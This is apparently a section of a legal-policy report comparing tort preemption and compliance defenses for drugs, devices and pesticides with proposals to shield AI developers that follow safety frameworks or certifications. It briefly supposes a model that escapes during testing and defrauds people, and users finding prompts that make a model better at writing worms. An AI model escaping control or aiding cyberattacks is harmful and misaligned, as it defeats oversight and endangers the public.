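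The California rule puts the duty on the company that controls the label's text. It is also hard on that company, which may have to pay for injuries from pills that only its competitors profited from.

### What drug lawsuits have revealed

The majority in *Levine* expected lawsuits to reveal dangers that the FDA had missed, and there is decent evidence that they sometimes do. In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), the physicians Aaron Kesselheim and Jerry Avorn described several cases in which lawsuits uncovered unpublished data on side effects or showed when a company learned of them.

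One of the best-known examples is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2008, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal published an analysis of Merck's internal documents. They had gained access to the documents as experts for plaintiffs in the litigation, which is a reason for some caution. Merck had tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems, and by April 2001 its own statisticians had found significantly more deaths among patients taking the drug than among those taking a placebo. The figures Merck gave the FDA that summer used a counting method that made the difference look smaller.

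These cases were selected, so we cannot infer from them how often lawsuits uncover new information. Some suits follow a published study or an FDA warning, as the Depo-Provera suits largely did. Publicity about lawsuits can also harm patients. A 2016 report described 31 people who stopped taking the blood thinner Xarelto after seeing lawyers' advertisements. Most then had a stroke or a similar event, and two died. One of the report's authors worked for a company that sold Xarelto.

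### An AI developer can change its framework alone

The courts mostly decided the drug cases by asking whether the company could lawfully have taken more care on its own. They held Wyeth liable because it could have, but not PLIVA or Mutual, which could not. Without an express preemption clause like the one in *Riegel*, a company has to point to a law that stopped it from taking more care.

An AI developer cannot cite any such law. In the hospital case, the developer could have lowered its cyberattack threshold at any time, and the state AI laws would have required it only to publish and justify the change. Wyeth had less freedom because the FDA could have rejected its new warning afterward. The developer can also raise the threshold on its own, whereas a drug company cannot use the label-change rule to weaken a warning.

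A developer would have a much better argument if a regulator could refuse stricter safeguards. Suppose the developer gave a regulator all its test results and asked to lower the threshold, and the regulator refused because the extra safeguards would keep hospitals from using the model to find flaws in their own systems. It would be unfair to hold the developer liable for obeying. The test from *Albrecht* would suit this case well, because the developer could rely on the refusal only if it had disclosed everything it knew about the danger.

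Legislators could also accidentally put developers in the generic makers' position. If a law made every company adopt one standard framework and forbade departures from it, a company that discovered a new danger could not respond on its own, and people injured by that danger might have nobody to sue. A law that sets only a minimum avoids this problem because companies can do more than it requires.

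## Pesticide labels: the Supreme Court's 2026 extension of the device rule

A company's freedom to take more care on its own decided most of the drug cases, but it may not matter once Congress has written a preemption clause. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a man with cancer could not sue Monsanto for leaving a cancer warning off the label of its weedkiller Roundup. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one. Monsanto had drafted the label, as Medtronic had for its catheter, and the Court treated the EPA's approval much as it had treated the FDA's in *Riegel*.

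### Roundup and the EPA's view of glyphosate

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of blood cancer. In 2019 he sued Monsanto, a subsidiary of Bayer, in Missouri. A jury awarded him $1.25 million on his failure-to-warn claim.

The case concerned glyphosate, Roundup's weed-killing ingredient. The EPA first approved the label without a cancer warning in 1974, and in 1991 it classified glyphosate as unlikely to cause cancer in humans. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The EPA commissioned new reviews and repeated its conclusion in 2017, 2019 and 2020. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union also think glyphosate does not cause cancer. A federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision in 2022, but the approved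 label stayed in force.

Most courts, including two federal appeals courts, had let claims like Durnell's proceed. A third federal appeals court blocked them in 2024, and the Supreme Court took Durnell's case to settle the disagreement.

### How an approved label became a federal requirement

The governing statute is the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, which Congress passed in 1947 and greatly strengthened in 1972. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion reasons from it in four steps:

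1. The manufacturer proposes a label and gives the EPA its data on the product's formula, tests and possible harms.
2. Before registering the pesticide for sale, the EPA must determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health and nothing false or misleading.
3. The manufacturer must then use that label. It needs the EPA's permission to change most of it, and can face civil or criminal penalties for using a different one.
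4. States may not impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A tort duty to add a cancer warning is such a requirement, so federal law preempts it.

The third step turns the EPA's opinion of a company's draft label into a federal requirement. Kavanaugh took this step from *Riegel*, which he called "dispositive". The device clause is nearly identical to the pesticide clause, and a device maker must also keep to the label the FDA approved.

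Kavanaugh distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which the Court declined to block failure-to-warn claims by farmers who said a pesticide had stunted their crops. He reasoned that the EPA had not reviewed whether that pesticide worked, whereas it does review safety. The protection therefore covers only what the agency examined, which is also why Medtronic lost in *Lohr* but won in *Riegel*.

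It is less clear whether the EPA must have considered the particular danger. Kavanaugh stressed that Monsanto was relying on a "specific determination" about cancer warnings, not merely on registration. But he also wrote that when the agency approves a label, it judges that the label omits no necessary warning. That judgment could cover dangers nobody at the agency had thought about.

### Jackson's dissent

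Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented because she thought Durnell had a parallel claim. Federal law forbids the sale of a "misbranded" pesticide, which includes one whose label lacks an adequate warning. Missouri tort law also requires an adequate warning, so in her view it added nothing to the federal requirement.

She also relied on a provision that registration is not a defense to "any offense" under the Act. Registration is only prima facie evidence of compliance, which the other side can rebut. She reasoned that if an approved label can still be unlawful, the approval cannot settle what the law requires.

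Her best example involved Monsanto itself. In 1999, the EPA approved a label for a Roundup product with no warning that the container could leak. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it penalized Monsanto for misbranding.

Kavanaugh answered that Durnell's argument worked at "far too high a level of generality". Almost every failure-to-warn claim alleges an inadequate warning, so under his argument almost all of them would fall outside the clause. Kavanaugh read the no-defense sentence as applying only to EPA enforcement, and as a leftover from the 1947 law, which required the government to register any pesticide a company submitted. He also relied on the federal government's assurance that the EPA does not pursue companies for using approved labels.

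The leaking container makes that assurance hard to accept, and Kavanaugh treated something the EPA had already done as hypothetical. Jackson had the stronger argument about that sentence. But under her reading, the preemption clause would protect little beyond the specific wording that EPA regulations prescribe, such as "CAUTION" for a pesticide that moderately irritates the skin. Juries in different states could still disagree about whether the same approved label needed a cancer warning, which fits badly with a clause that Congress titled "Uniformity".

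The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added the warning without permission. Jackson pointed to at least six times the EPA had let companies add state-specific cancer warnings as "minor modifications", once for another Bayer subsidiary. Kavanaugh read the regulations differently, but added that Monsanto would win even if she were right, because Missouri would be requiring a warning that the EPA had not. Wyeth lost to Diana Levine because it was free to strengthen its label, but under an express preemption clause like this one, that freedom does not help the injured person.

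### When new evidence arrives after approval

Durnell warned about regulatory lag, the delay between new evidence of a danger and the agency's response. A label could be adequate when the EPA approved it and dangerously out of date ten years later.

Kavanaugh thought the statute dealt with this. Manufacturers must tell the EPA about new evidence of harm, or face penalties. The agency can demand more data, order a new warning or suspend sales, and it must formally review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can petition it to act and can challenge a refusal in court. He also thought it unfair to punish a company retroactively for using a label the government required.

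These powers may lead to a better label, but they do not compensate anyone injured in the meantime. They also depend on the agency having enough staff and being willing to use them. Unlike a plaintiff in discovery, a petitioner cannot demand a company's internal documents. Jackson, quoting *Bates*, argued that lawsuits can be a "catalyst" that makes companies look for dangers. The unfairness argument is also weaker when a company knows of a danger but has not asked to add a warning, since it can apply for a label change at any time.

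Glyphosate is a poor example of lag, because the EPA reconsidered the evidence soon after the 2015 classification and disagreed with it. The Second Circuit's *Yousefzadeh v. Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc* (2026), decided that July under a similar clause for nonprescription drugs, is a much better one. It concerned oral phenylephrine, the decongestant in many cold medicines:

- In 1994, the FDA recognized the drug as effective, and its rules required labels to present it as a decongestant.
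- By 2016, according to the buyers who sued, studies had made it clear that the drug worked no better than a placebo. They allege that companies have sold at least $12 billion of it since.
- In 2023, the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that it did not work.
- In November 2024, the FDA agreed and proposed to stop allowing its sale as a decongestant, but let sales continue until the change became final.

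The court held that federal law preempted most of the buyers' claims because the companies had used the label the FDA required, even though the FDA had concluded that the label was wrong. But the court revived claims over the phrase "Maximum Strength" and over brand-name products that the FDA had approved individually, whose makers can update their labels without waiting for permission.

### What Roundup users can still claim

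The pesticide clause is narrower than the device clause because it covers only labeling and packaging. A state can still ban a pesticide. Under *Bates*, people can still sue over a pesticide's design or manufacture, or over careless testing.

Some Roundup claims have therefore continued to reach juries. In the first trial after the ruling, a lawyer for three women told a Missouri jury that Monsanto had minimized decades of worrying tests, ghostwritten scientific papers and "engineered a dubious EPA approval", in the words of Law360's *Monsanto Starts First Roundup Trial Since High Court Ruling*. The jury found for the company in late October (Claims Journal, *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms*, 2026). That month, the Supreme Court sent a California man's $28 million award back to the lower courts for reconsideration (Law360, *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict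 After Durnell*).

Bayer will still pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades under a settlement for thousands of cancer patients that a court approved on November 20, according to the Associated Press' *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weedkiller caused* (2026).

### Toothpaste, painkillers and devices

Kavanaugh noted that several other federal statutes have similar clauses. Dechert expects the ruling to matter for nonprescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

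A federal judge in New York cited the Supreme Court's decision the same day, in *Brower v. Colgate-Palmolive*. The plaintiffs alleged that Colgate had not disclosed lead and mercury in its toothpaste. The judge called the FDA's rules for toothpaste labels "comprehensive and granular" and blocked that claim because they don't require such a disclosure. Yeary explains that claims over voluntary slogans such as "Whole Mouth Health" could proceed because federal law already forbids misleading statements and the FDA's rules did not address those slogans.

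*Brower* goes further than *Durnell*. In *Durnell*, the EPA had repeatedly studied whether glyphosate causes cancer. In *Brower*, the judge inferred from the detail of the FDA's rules that the agency had deliberately left heavy metals out. That inference is a much weaker reason to end a claim, since detailed rules can still miss something.

A company's freedom to add a warning still matters in some cases. Two weeks before the decongestant ruling, the same appeals court held in a case about the painkiller acetaminophen that makers of nonprescription drugs could supplement the pregnancy warning the FDA requires, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*.

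Lawyers for device makers want to extend *Durnell*. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) argues that the decision undermines parallel claims based on the FDA's general manufacturing rules, because those rules are not specific enough. The firm also attacks the injury-reporting theory in *Stengel* as a demand for a warning the FDA did not require. This is advocacy, and the manufacturing argument is not very convincing. The plaintiff in *Durnell* challenged a label the EPA had approved and required, but a patient who alleges that a company broke a federal manufacturing rule is not challenging anything the FDA approved.

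### If an agency approved AI safety frameworks

*Durnell* gives AI developers no defense today, because no federal agency approves their frameworks and no federal clause displaces state duties that go beyond them. Congress could change both. The third column below assumes Congress has let an agency approve individual frameworks, made the approved version binding, and barred states from imposing safety requirements beyond it.

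| | Roundup's label | AI safety framework today | AI safety framework under such a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it? | Monsanto | The developer | The developer |
| Does an agency decide whether it is adequate? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the company change it alone? | Only in minor ways | Yes | Only in minor ways |
| Can injured people argue that it should have been stricter? | No | Yes | Probably not |

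In the hospital case, the patients could no longer argue that the cyberattack threshold was too high. It would not matter that the developer had proposed the threshold, or perhaps even that it could have added safeguards without permission. The patients could still sue if the developer had ignored the threshold.

Regulatory lag would be a bigger problem than it is for pesticides, because AI models and their uses change much faster. Suppose a month after approval, users discovered a way of prompting the model that made it much better at writing worms. Anyone injured before the agency reacted would probably have no claim. And if other judges reasoned as in *Brower*, they could treat a detailed framework's omission of a danger as the agency's decision that no safeguard was necessary.

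The exact wording of the law would therefore matter a lot. A clause limited to the contents of frameworks, as the pesticide clause is limited to labels, might leave room for a claim that the model itself was defective, but a clause as broad as the one for devices would not. Judges would probably read the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, or in any other federal AI law, with *Durnell* in mind.

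Legislators who want to keep tort suits should say so directly. Durnell's claim failed even though the pesticide statute provides that registration is no defense. For nonprescription drugs, Congress wrote a similar uniformity clause but exempted product liability claims. That clause defeated the decongestant buyers' claims, but people can still sue over injuries. An AI law could include the same exemption and still give developers a single national framework to follow.

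Such a law might also face a constitutional challenge. Justice Thomas joined the majority but questioned the pesticide statute in a solo concurrence. He thought it probably regulates more than interstate commerce and may give the EPA lawmaking power that belongs to Congress. He also doubted whether an agency's decision is one of the "Laws" that the Constitution places above state law. If the Court shared that last doubt, an agency's approval of a framework might not block a tort suit, even if the law had a clause like the pesticide statute's.

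## Michigan's immunity for approved drugs, 1996 to 2024

Michigan's legislature protected drug companies by changing the state's own tort law. From 1996 until early 2024, a company that sold an FDA-approved drug had a nearly complete defense against claims by Michigan patients. Unlike the companies that escaped liability in the device, generic drug and pesticide cases, it didn't need to show that federal law displaced state tort law. No other state had a compliance defense for drugs this strong.

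### What the statute did

Until 1995, Michigan followed the usual rule that compliance with a standard was evidence but not conclusive proof. That year, as part of a package of tort reforms, the legislature made FDA approval conclusive for drugs. Under section 600.2946(5) of the Michigan Compiled Laws, an approved drug was "not defective or unreasonably dangerous, and the manufacturer or seller is not liable". The drug and its label had to comply with the approval when they left the company's control, so a patient could presumably still sue over a contaminated batch.

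A company lost the defense in three situations:

- it sold the drug after the FDA had ordered it off the market or withdrawn approval;
- it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information it had to give the FDA, and with accurate information the agency would have refused or withdrawn approval;
- it bribed an FDA official to get or keep the approval.

The first exception, for drugs sold after the FDA ordered their withdrawal, rarely helped anyone. Companies often withdraw a dangerous drug before the FDA orders them to, and the exception did not cover patients who bought the drug before an order.

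Diana Levine won her case against Wyeth in Vermont but would probably have lost in Michigan, because the FDA had approved Phenergan and Wyeth had used the approved label.

Patients who had taken the diet drugs known as fen-phen argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to the FDA. A majority of the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in *Judith H Robards v Joyce E Kaferle MD* (2003), which lawyers know as *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham*. The majority said that the FDA judges a drug's safety for reasons unrelated to Michigan tort law, and that the legislature had only decided what legal effect that judgment would have in a Michigan court. It compared this to a statute that relies on official weights and measures. Justice Marilyn Kelly dissented, arguing that the FDA changes its standards over time, so legislators could not have known what they were adopting.

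### Why the fraud exception was hard to use

Legislators had written the fraud exception for companies that hid a danger from the FDA. In 2001, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Buckman* that patients could not sue a company for deceiving the agency. Courts then had to decide whether patients could still prove deception to defeat Michigan's immunity.

Julia Garcia took the painkiller Duract in 1997, a few months after the FDA approved it. Her liver failed and she needed a transplant. She argued that *Buckman* had made the fraud exception unusable and that the court should therefore strike down the whole immunity. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the Sixth Circuit agreed only in part. It held that a patient could use the fraud and bribery exceptions only if the FDA had found fraud or bribery. It kept the rest of the statute because it thought Michigan's legislators would have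 preferred immunity with a narrower exception to no immunity. Garcia had offered no evidence of fraud, so she would have lost under the original exception too.

The Sixth Circuit later applied the same rule to a patient who alleged that Genentech had failed to send safety updates to the FDA after approval. Sullivan (2019), writing on a defense lawyers' blog, reports a similar result in Michigan's own courts. In *Trees v. Pfizer* (2018), Pfizer kept its immunity despite alleged failures to monitor a drug after approval.

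The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed with *Garcia* in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert & Co* (2006). The case concerned Rezulin, a diabetes drug that damaged some patients' livers. Its maker changed the label four times before withdrawing the drug in 2000. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that the *Buckman* plaintiffs had sued over the deception itself, while the Rezulin patients were making ordinary claims about a dangerous product. Fraud would come up only if the company chose to rely on its FDA approval, and proving fraud would not be enough for the patients to win. He also reasoned that Michigan was regulating tort suits, a traditional state responsibility, rather than policing fraud on a federal agency.

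Calabresi also doubted that the exception would flood the FDA with unnecessary paperwork, as the Supreme Court had feared in *Buckman*. He reasoned that companies already had a reason to disclose too much, because juries in ordinary drug cases could hear evidence that a company had misled the agency.

The U.S. Supreme Court took the case, *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent* (2008), but split four to four, with Chief Justice Roberts not participating. The tie let the Rezulin suits continue but set no precedent. So a Michigan patient could try to prove fraud in a federal court in Manhattan but not in one in Detroit.

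*Desiano* seems closer to what the legislature intended. *Garcia* left Michigan with a version of the statute that the legislature had never passed, in which a company that hid a danger kept its immunity unless the FDA discovered this and made a finding. But the Sixth Circuit was right that the exception would have required a jury to decide what the FDA would have done with the missing information, which *Buckman* was meant to prevent.

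An FDA finding of fraud was also unlikely. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff, summarizes testimony that federal agencies hesitate to pursue fraud cases because a conviction would bar the company from selling to Medicare and Medicaid.

### What happened to the Vioxx claims

Some Michigan residents sued in other states to avoid the immunity, usually without success. In *Rowe v. Hoffmann-La Roche Inc.* (2007), a Michigan man blamed the acne drug Accutane for making him suicidal. The manufacturer was based in New Jersey, where FDA approval creates only a rebuttable presumption that a warning is adequate. The New Jersey Supreme Court applied Michigan law anyway and dismissed his case.

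More than 1,000 Michigan residents had also sued Merck in New Jersey over the painkiller Vioxx. Their cases were still pending when Merck announced a $4.85 billion national settlement in November 2007. According to a Claims Journal report from that December, supporters of the plaintiffs credited this to a sympathetic judge, who had put the cases on hold while Michigan's legislature debated repeal. Merck said Michigan residents with pending cases had the same rights under the settlement as anyone else. Democratic legislators were therefore wrong to say the law would shut Michigan residents out completely, although it is unclear how many were paid.

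A consultant for the drug industry said this destroyed the credibility of the campaign for repeal. The campaign's best-known member, Leslie Richter, whose husband died after taking Vioxx, was one of the New Jersey plaintiffs. But a lawyer for several Michigan residents said a settlement had been their only hope after *Rowe*. They were lucky that Merck wanted a nationwide deal. Anyone who never sued because they accepted that the law barred it could not take part in the settlement.

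The state's own suit against Merck failed. Its Medicaid program had spent more than $20 million on Vioxx, and in 2008 the attorney general sued to recover the money, alleging that Merck had lied about the drug's safety. The suit relied on a statute against false Medicaid claims and did not allege that Vioxx had injured anyone. But in *Attorney General v Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp* (2011), two of the three judges on the Michigan Court of Appeals panel held that it was a product liability action. The product liability statute defined such an action to include "damage to property", and they reasoned that money is property. The court had used the same reasoning in 2006 against a man who wanted a refund for his Vioxx and had suffered no heart trouble.

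The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Attorney General v. Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp* (2011). Kelly dissented again. She thought that calling the Medicaid payments property damage defied common sense, and she was probably right about how most people would read the phrase. The defense against injury claims now also applied to the state's claim that Merck had cheated it.

Courts later extended the immunity further. The Senate staff analysis reports that Michigan men could not share in a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars over Risperdal, an antipsychotic that made some male patients grow breasts. In 2020, judges relied on the immunity to dismiss opioid suits by the state and by Monroe County, even though the suits included claims of public nuisance and fraudulent marketing.

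### Whether the law attracted drug companies

In 1995, supporters argued that lawsuits left companies less money for research, discouraged newer and safer drugs, and raised insurance premiums. Legislators also hoped to make the state more attractive to drug makers, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court won't hear drugmaker immunity challenge* (2011). The Federalist Society's *State-Level Protection for Good-Faith Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2006) defended the law by arguing that the FDA, not judges and juries, should decide whether drugs are safe.

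There is little sign that the law brought companies to Michigan. The best-known evidence that it didn't is Pfizer's 2007 announcement that it would close its large research center in Ann Arbor. One closure is weak evidence, though, because Pfizer was cutting costs worldwide and might have left sooner without the law.

A better reason for doubt is that the immunity generally depended on where the patient lived. Hoffmann-La Roche benefited from Michigan's law while based in New Jersey. If it had moved to Michigan, it would still have faced suits from Ohio patients under Ohio law. The statute was therefore a poor way to attract employers.

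Cheaper drugs were another promised benefit. MIRS's *Ending Drug Immunity Gets Unanimous Committee Support* (2023) reported that Jim Runestad, a Republican state senator, said he had seen no proof of lower prices. Any saving would have been hard to detect, because Michigan is a small part of a national market.

### The repeal

Legislators introduced 19 bills to repeal the immunity before one succeeded, according to the Michigan Senate Democrats' *Bipartisan legislation sponsored by Sen. Irwin would restore justice to residents*. In 2007, a repeal bill passed the Democratic House, but the Republican Senate did not take it up. By 2023, Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, and some Republicans had changed their minds. Senator Jeff Irwin's bill, SB 410, passed the Senate 30 to 8 (MIRS, *Senate Votes To Strip Liability Immunity Law*, 2023).

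The House Fiscal Agency's *Remove Exemption of FDA-Approved Drugs from Product Liability* (2023) lists who took each side:

| For repeal | Against repeal |
|---|---|
| Department of the Attorney General | Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America |
| Michigan Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers | Consumer Healthcare Products Association |
| Michigan Health and Hospital Association | Michigan Chamber of Commerce |
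| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan | Michigan Manufacturers Association |
| Families Against Narcotics | Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies |

The insurer and the hospitals had reasons to support repeal, even though neither group usually welcomes more lawsuits. An insurer pays to treat people injured by drugs and can sometimes recover the cost from the manufacturer. Patients who cannot sue the manufacturer have more reason to sue the hospital.

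Supporters of repeal also argued that the FDA learns from lawsuits about dangers that nobody had found before approval. Opponents answered that the agency's review was rigorous and that the law already had exceptions for dishonest companies. They suggested replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug was safe.

Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the bill in December 2023 to create "a stronger path to hold drug companies accountable" (Michigan Public's *Governor signs repeal of Michigan's drug immunity law* (2023)). Attorney General Dana Nessel said the bill "was never about opening the floodgates of litigation" (Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal* (2023)). The repeal took effect on February 13, 2024. Drug companies kept a rebuttable presumption of non-liability and limits on damages for pain and suffering (Faegre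 Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* (2024)), so the opponents got something close to the compromise they had proposed.

The repeal does not help people injured by a drug before it took effect. Michigan courts normally apply a new statute only to later events unless the legislature says otherwise, and Bexis (2024) notes that the repeal specified only an effective date. Irwin himself did not expect payouts for past injuries. In October 2024, a federal judge in Illinois applied the old law to a Michigan woman who had sued over Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease. She argued that Illinois's interest in regulating its own companies outweighed Michigan's interest in enforcing a rule it had repealed. According to Reed Smith's *Michigan Repeal Of Product Liability Protection Is Not Retroactive* (2024), the judge answered that legislators would have made the repeal retroactive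 if they had wanted to abandon the rule for past cases.

### The weaker Texas presumption

Some states protect drug companies less than Michigan did. New Jersey, Ohio and Oregon, for example, generally bar punitive damages over approved drugs unless the company deceived the FDA. In 2003, Texas adopted a rebuttable presumption that a company is not liable for failing to warn if it used the warnings the FDA approved. The presumption, in section 82.007 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, does not cover design or manufacturing claims.

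A patient can rebut the presumption in five ways. Three resemble Michigan's exceptions for fraud, bribery and sales after an FDA order. Another applies to doctors who prescribe a drug for an unapproved use. The fifth, which seems the most useful, applies when a company promoted the drug for an unapproved use and that use injured the patient. But the patient cannot rebut it just by proving that the approved warning was inadequate, which is what a failure-to-warn claim normally requires.

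The next section of the code, 82.008, creates a similar presumption for other products that comply with mandatory federal safety standards or have federal approval. A plaintiff can rebut this presumption by showing that the standards or the approval process did not adequately protect the public.

| | Michigan drugs, 1996–2024 | Texas drugs | Other products in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Nearly all product liability claims | Failure to warn | Design, formula and labeling |
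| Can the plaintiff argue that the approved standard was too weak? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the plaintiff rely on deception of the agency? | Federal courts disagreed | Only if the FDA found it, in federal court | Yes, under the statute's text |

Federal courts have made the drug presumption harder to rebut than it looks. Christopher Lofton took Motrin for a fever in May 2000, developed a rare reaction that destroys the skin, and died within two weeks. His family argued that the manufacturer had withheld information from the FDA. The Fifth Circuit followed *Garcia* and rejected the claim in *Lofton v. McNeil Consumer & Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2012). The FDA had already considered a similar accusation and said it had no evidence that ibuprofen makers had hidden anything. In a later case about the antipsychotic Abilify, the court confirmed that a patient must show that the FDA itself found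 fraud.

The presumption survived even though federal law had blocked one of the main ways to rebut it. Sullivan (2017) describes a plaintiff who tried and failed to use *Lofton* to get around the presumption. The Fifth Circuit (2014) upheld a ruling that the presumption barred a prostate cancer patient's failure-to-warn claims over two Novartis drugs.

### If the company approved its own product

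Both states relied on the FDA to judge the drug independently of the company. If a legislature copied Michigan's statute for AI but replaced FDA approval with the developer's approval of its own safety framework, a developer would be immune whenever its model complied with that framework. The exceptions would have no effect, because a company cannot defraud or bribe itself and would decide whether to withdraw its own approval.

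A law shielding developers who follow their own safety frameworks might be unconstitutional in Michigan. The court in *Taylor* upheld the drug statute because the FDA made its findings for purposes unrelated to the statute, and it noted that legislators may not delegate lawmaking to private parties. They may refer to a private standard if it, too, was written for unrelated purposes. A developer could argue that it wrote its framework to manage risk, before any shield existed. That argument would be much less convincing for a version it wrote after the law had made the framework a defense.

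The Texas drug presumption would protect developers nearly as well against failure-to-warn claims. Its rebuttals for fraud, bribery and defying an FDA order would be useless to plaintiffs. A plaintiff might still win by showing that the developer had promoted its model for a use the framework did not cover, so developers would have a reason to describe the covered uses as broadly as possible.

Extending the presumption in section 82.008 to self-written frameworks would do the least harm. A plaintiff could rebut it by proving the framework was inadequate, for example because its threshold for cyberattacks was too high. In a negligence suit the plaintiff would usually have to prove something very similar anyway, so the developer would gain little from having approved its own framework.

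## Proposals that add an outside check on AI developers

In Michigan and Texas, a drug company's defense depended on the FDA's approval of the drug. No agency approves AI safety frameworks, so several proposals would create a substitute, usually a private organization that the government licenses to assess developers. In return, some proposals would give legal protection to the developer, but the main AI safety bill in Congress would give it to the organization that assesses the developer.

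### Dean Ball's private certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made a detailed case for protecting the developer. The plan works in three steps:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can choose one of these bodies and apply for certification. The body publishes standards for safety and security, and audits the developer once a year.
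3. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

A developer would lose this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier found that it had broken the standards. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so people defrauded by a model that escaped during testing could still sue. Developers that did not apply for certification would face ordinary tort law.

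Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because the network has too many uses for its owner to answer for all of them. Ball thinks this applies even more to AI, since a company that sells intelligence could foresee almost any misuse. He also objects to letting judges and juries with no expertise write the first safety standards, in whatever order accident cases reach them. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran partly on Anthropic's models. If a business hurt someone while using Manus, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it had done little wrong.

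The comparison with the telephone is weak. A phone company can do little about fraud without listening to calls, but AI developers already test their models for specific kinds of misuse and train them to refuse. Negligence law also makes a developer liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, not for everything people do with its model. The worry about inexpert juries is better founded, particularly while there is little precedent.

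Ball also points out that only about half of the money paid in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine compensation program. But that program pays people who give up their right to sue. Ball's plan has no compensation program, so victims whose claims it blocked would get nothing from the developer.

Ball offers two weaker versions. In one, the immunity covers only harm below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the limit, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done the opposite, protecting developers only against the largest claims. In the other version, a rebuttable presumption replaces the immunity and applies to every tort claim. Ball expects some developers would then choose not to apply.

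### Whether certifiers would compete to be lenient

Since each developer would choose its own certifier, the least demanding certifier might attract the most customers. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the immunity of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

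This could work if the immunity is valuable enough. Suppose a lenient certifier has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the commission always revokes a certifier's license after a client causes one. Each client then has about a 4.9% chance of losing its immunity. With a stricter certifier whose five clients each have a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, that falls to about 2%. If the immunity is worth $1 billion to a developer, switching to the stricter certifier saves it about $29 million in expected losses. That isn't enough to make it switch if the stricter standards cost an extra $30 million to follow, as in the earlier example with three frameworks. If the immunity is worth $2 billion, the developer switches because the saving rises to about $58 million.

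The commission might not always revoke the license, though, because revocation would punish developers that had done nothing wrong. With so few frontier developers, it could also remove protection from much of the industry at once. Ball wants the penalty to be blunt so that the commission reserves it for serious misconduct, but developers will fear it less if they expect the commission to hesitate.

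In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects a race to the bottom among the auditors that Illinois will require AI companies to hire from 2028, because the companies will choose and pay them. Bullock argues that eventually only the uncertain prospect of a tort suit would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything. If so, giving audited developers immunity from tort claims would remove one of the main reasons to hire a good auditor.

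### SB 813 and the RISE Act

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. The Attorney General would have designated private organizations to certify AI models, each under its own plan for keeping risks acceptable. Certification would have given the developer a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass in 2025 and does not appear to have become law before the two-year session ended in August 2026.

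Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil suits over mistakes their models make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model, including its known limits and the instructions that shape its behavior. A developer that acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct would lose the protection.

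Under the RISE Act, which does not appear to have left committee, the check would come from the professional using the model, not from a certifier or agency judging whether it was safe enough. The professional decides whether to rely on the model and can still be liable for malpractice. The federal shield for suppliers of implant materials also leaves the injured person someone to sue. This is less reassuring for AI, because a doctor cannot inspect a model as easily as an implant maker can test a polymer.

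### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The main bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Representative Obernolte introduced it in July with Representative Trahan's support, and it grew out of their Great American AI Act draft. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

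Such minimums could make a real difference. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

The bill then adds two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether it has substantially followed its framework. As in Illinois, the auditor does not have to assess the quality of the framework itself.

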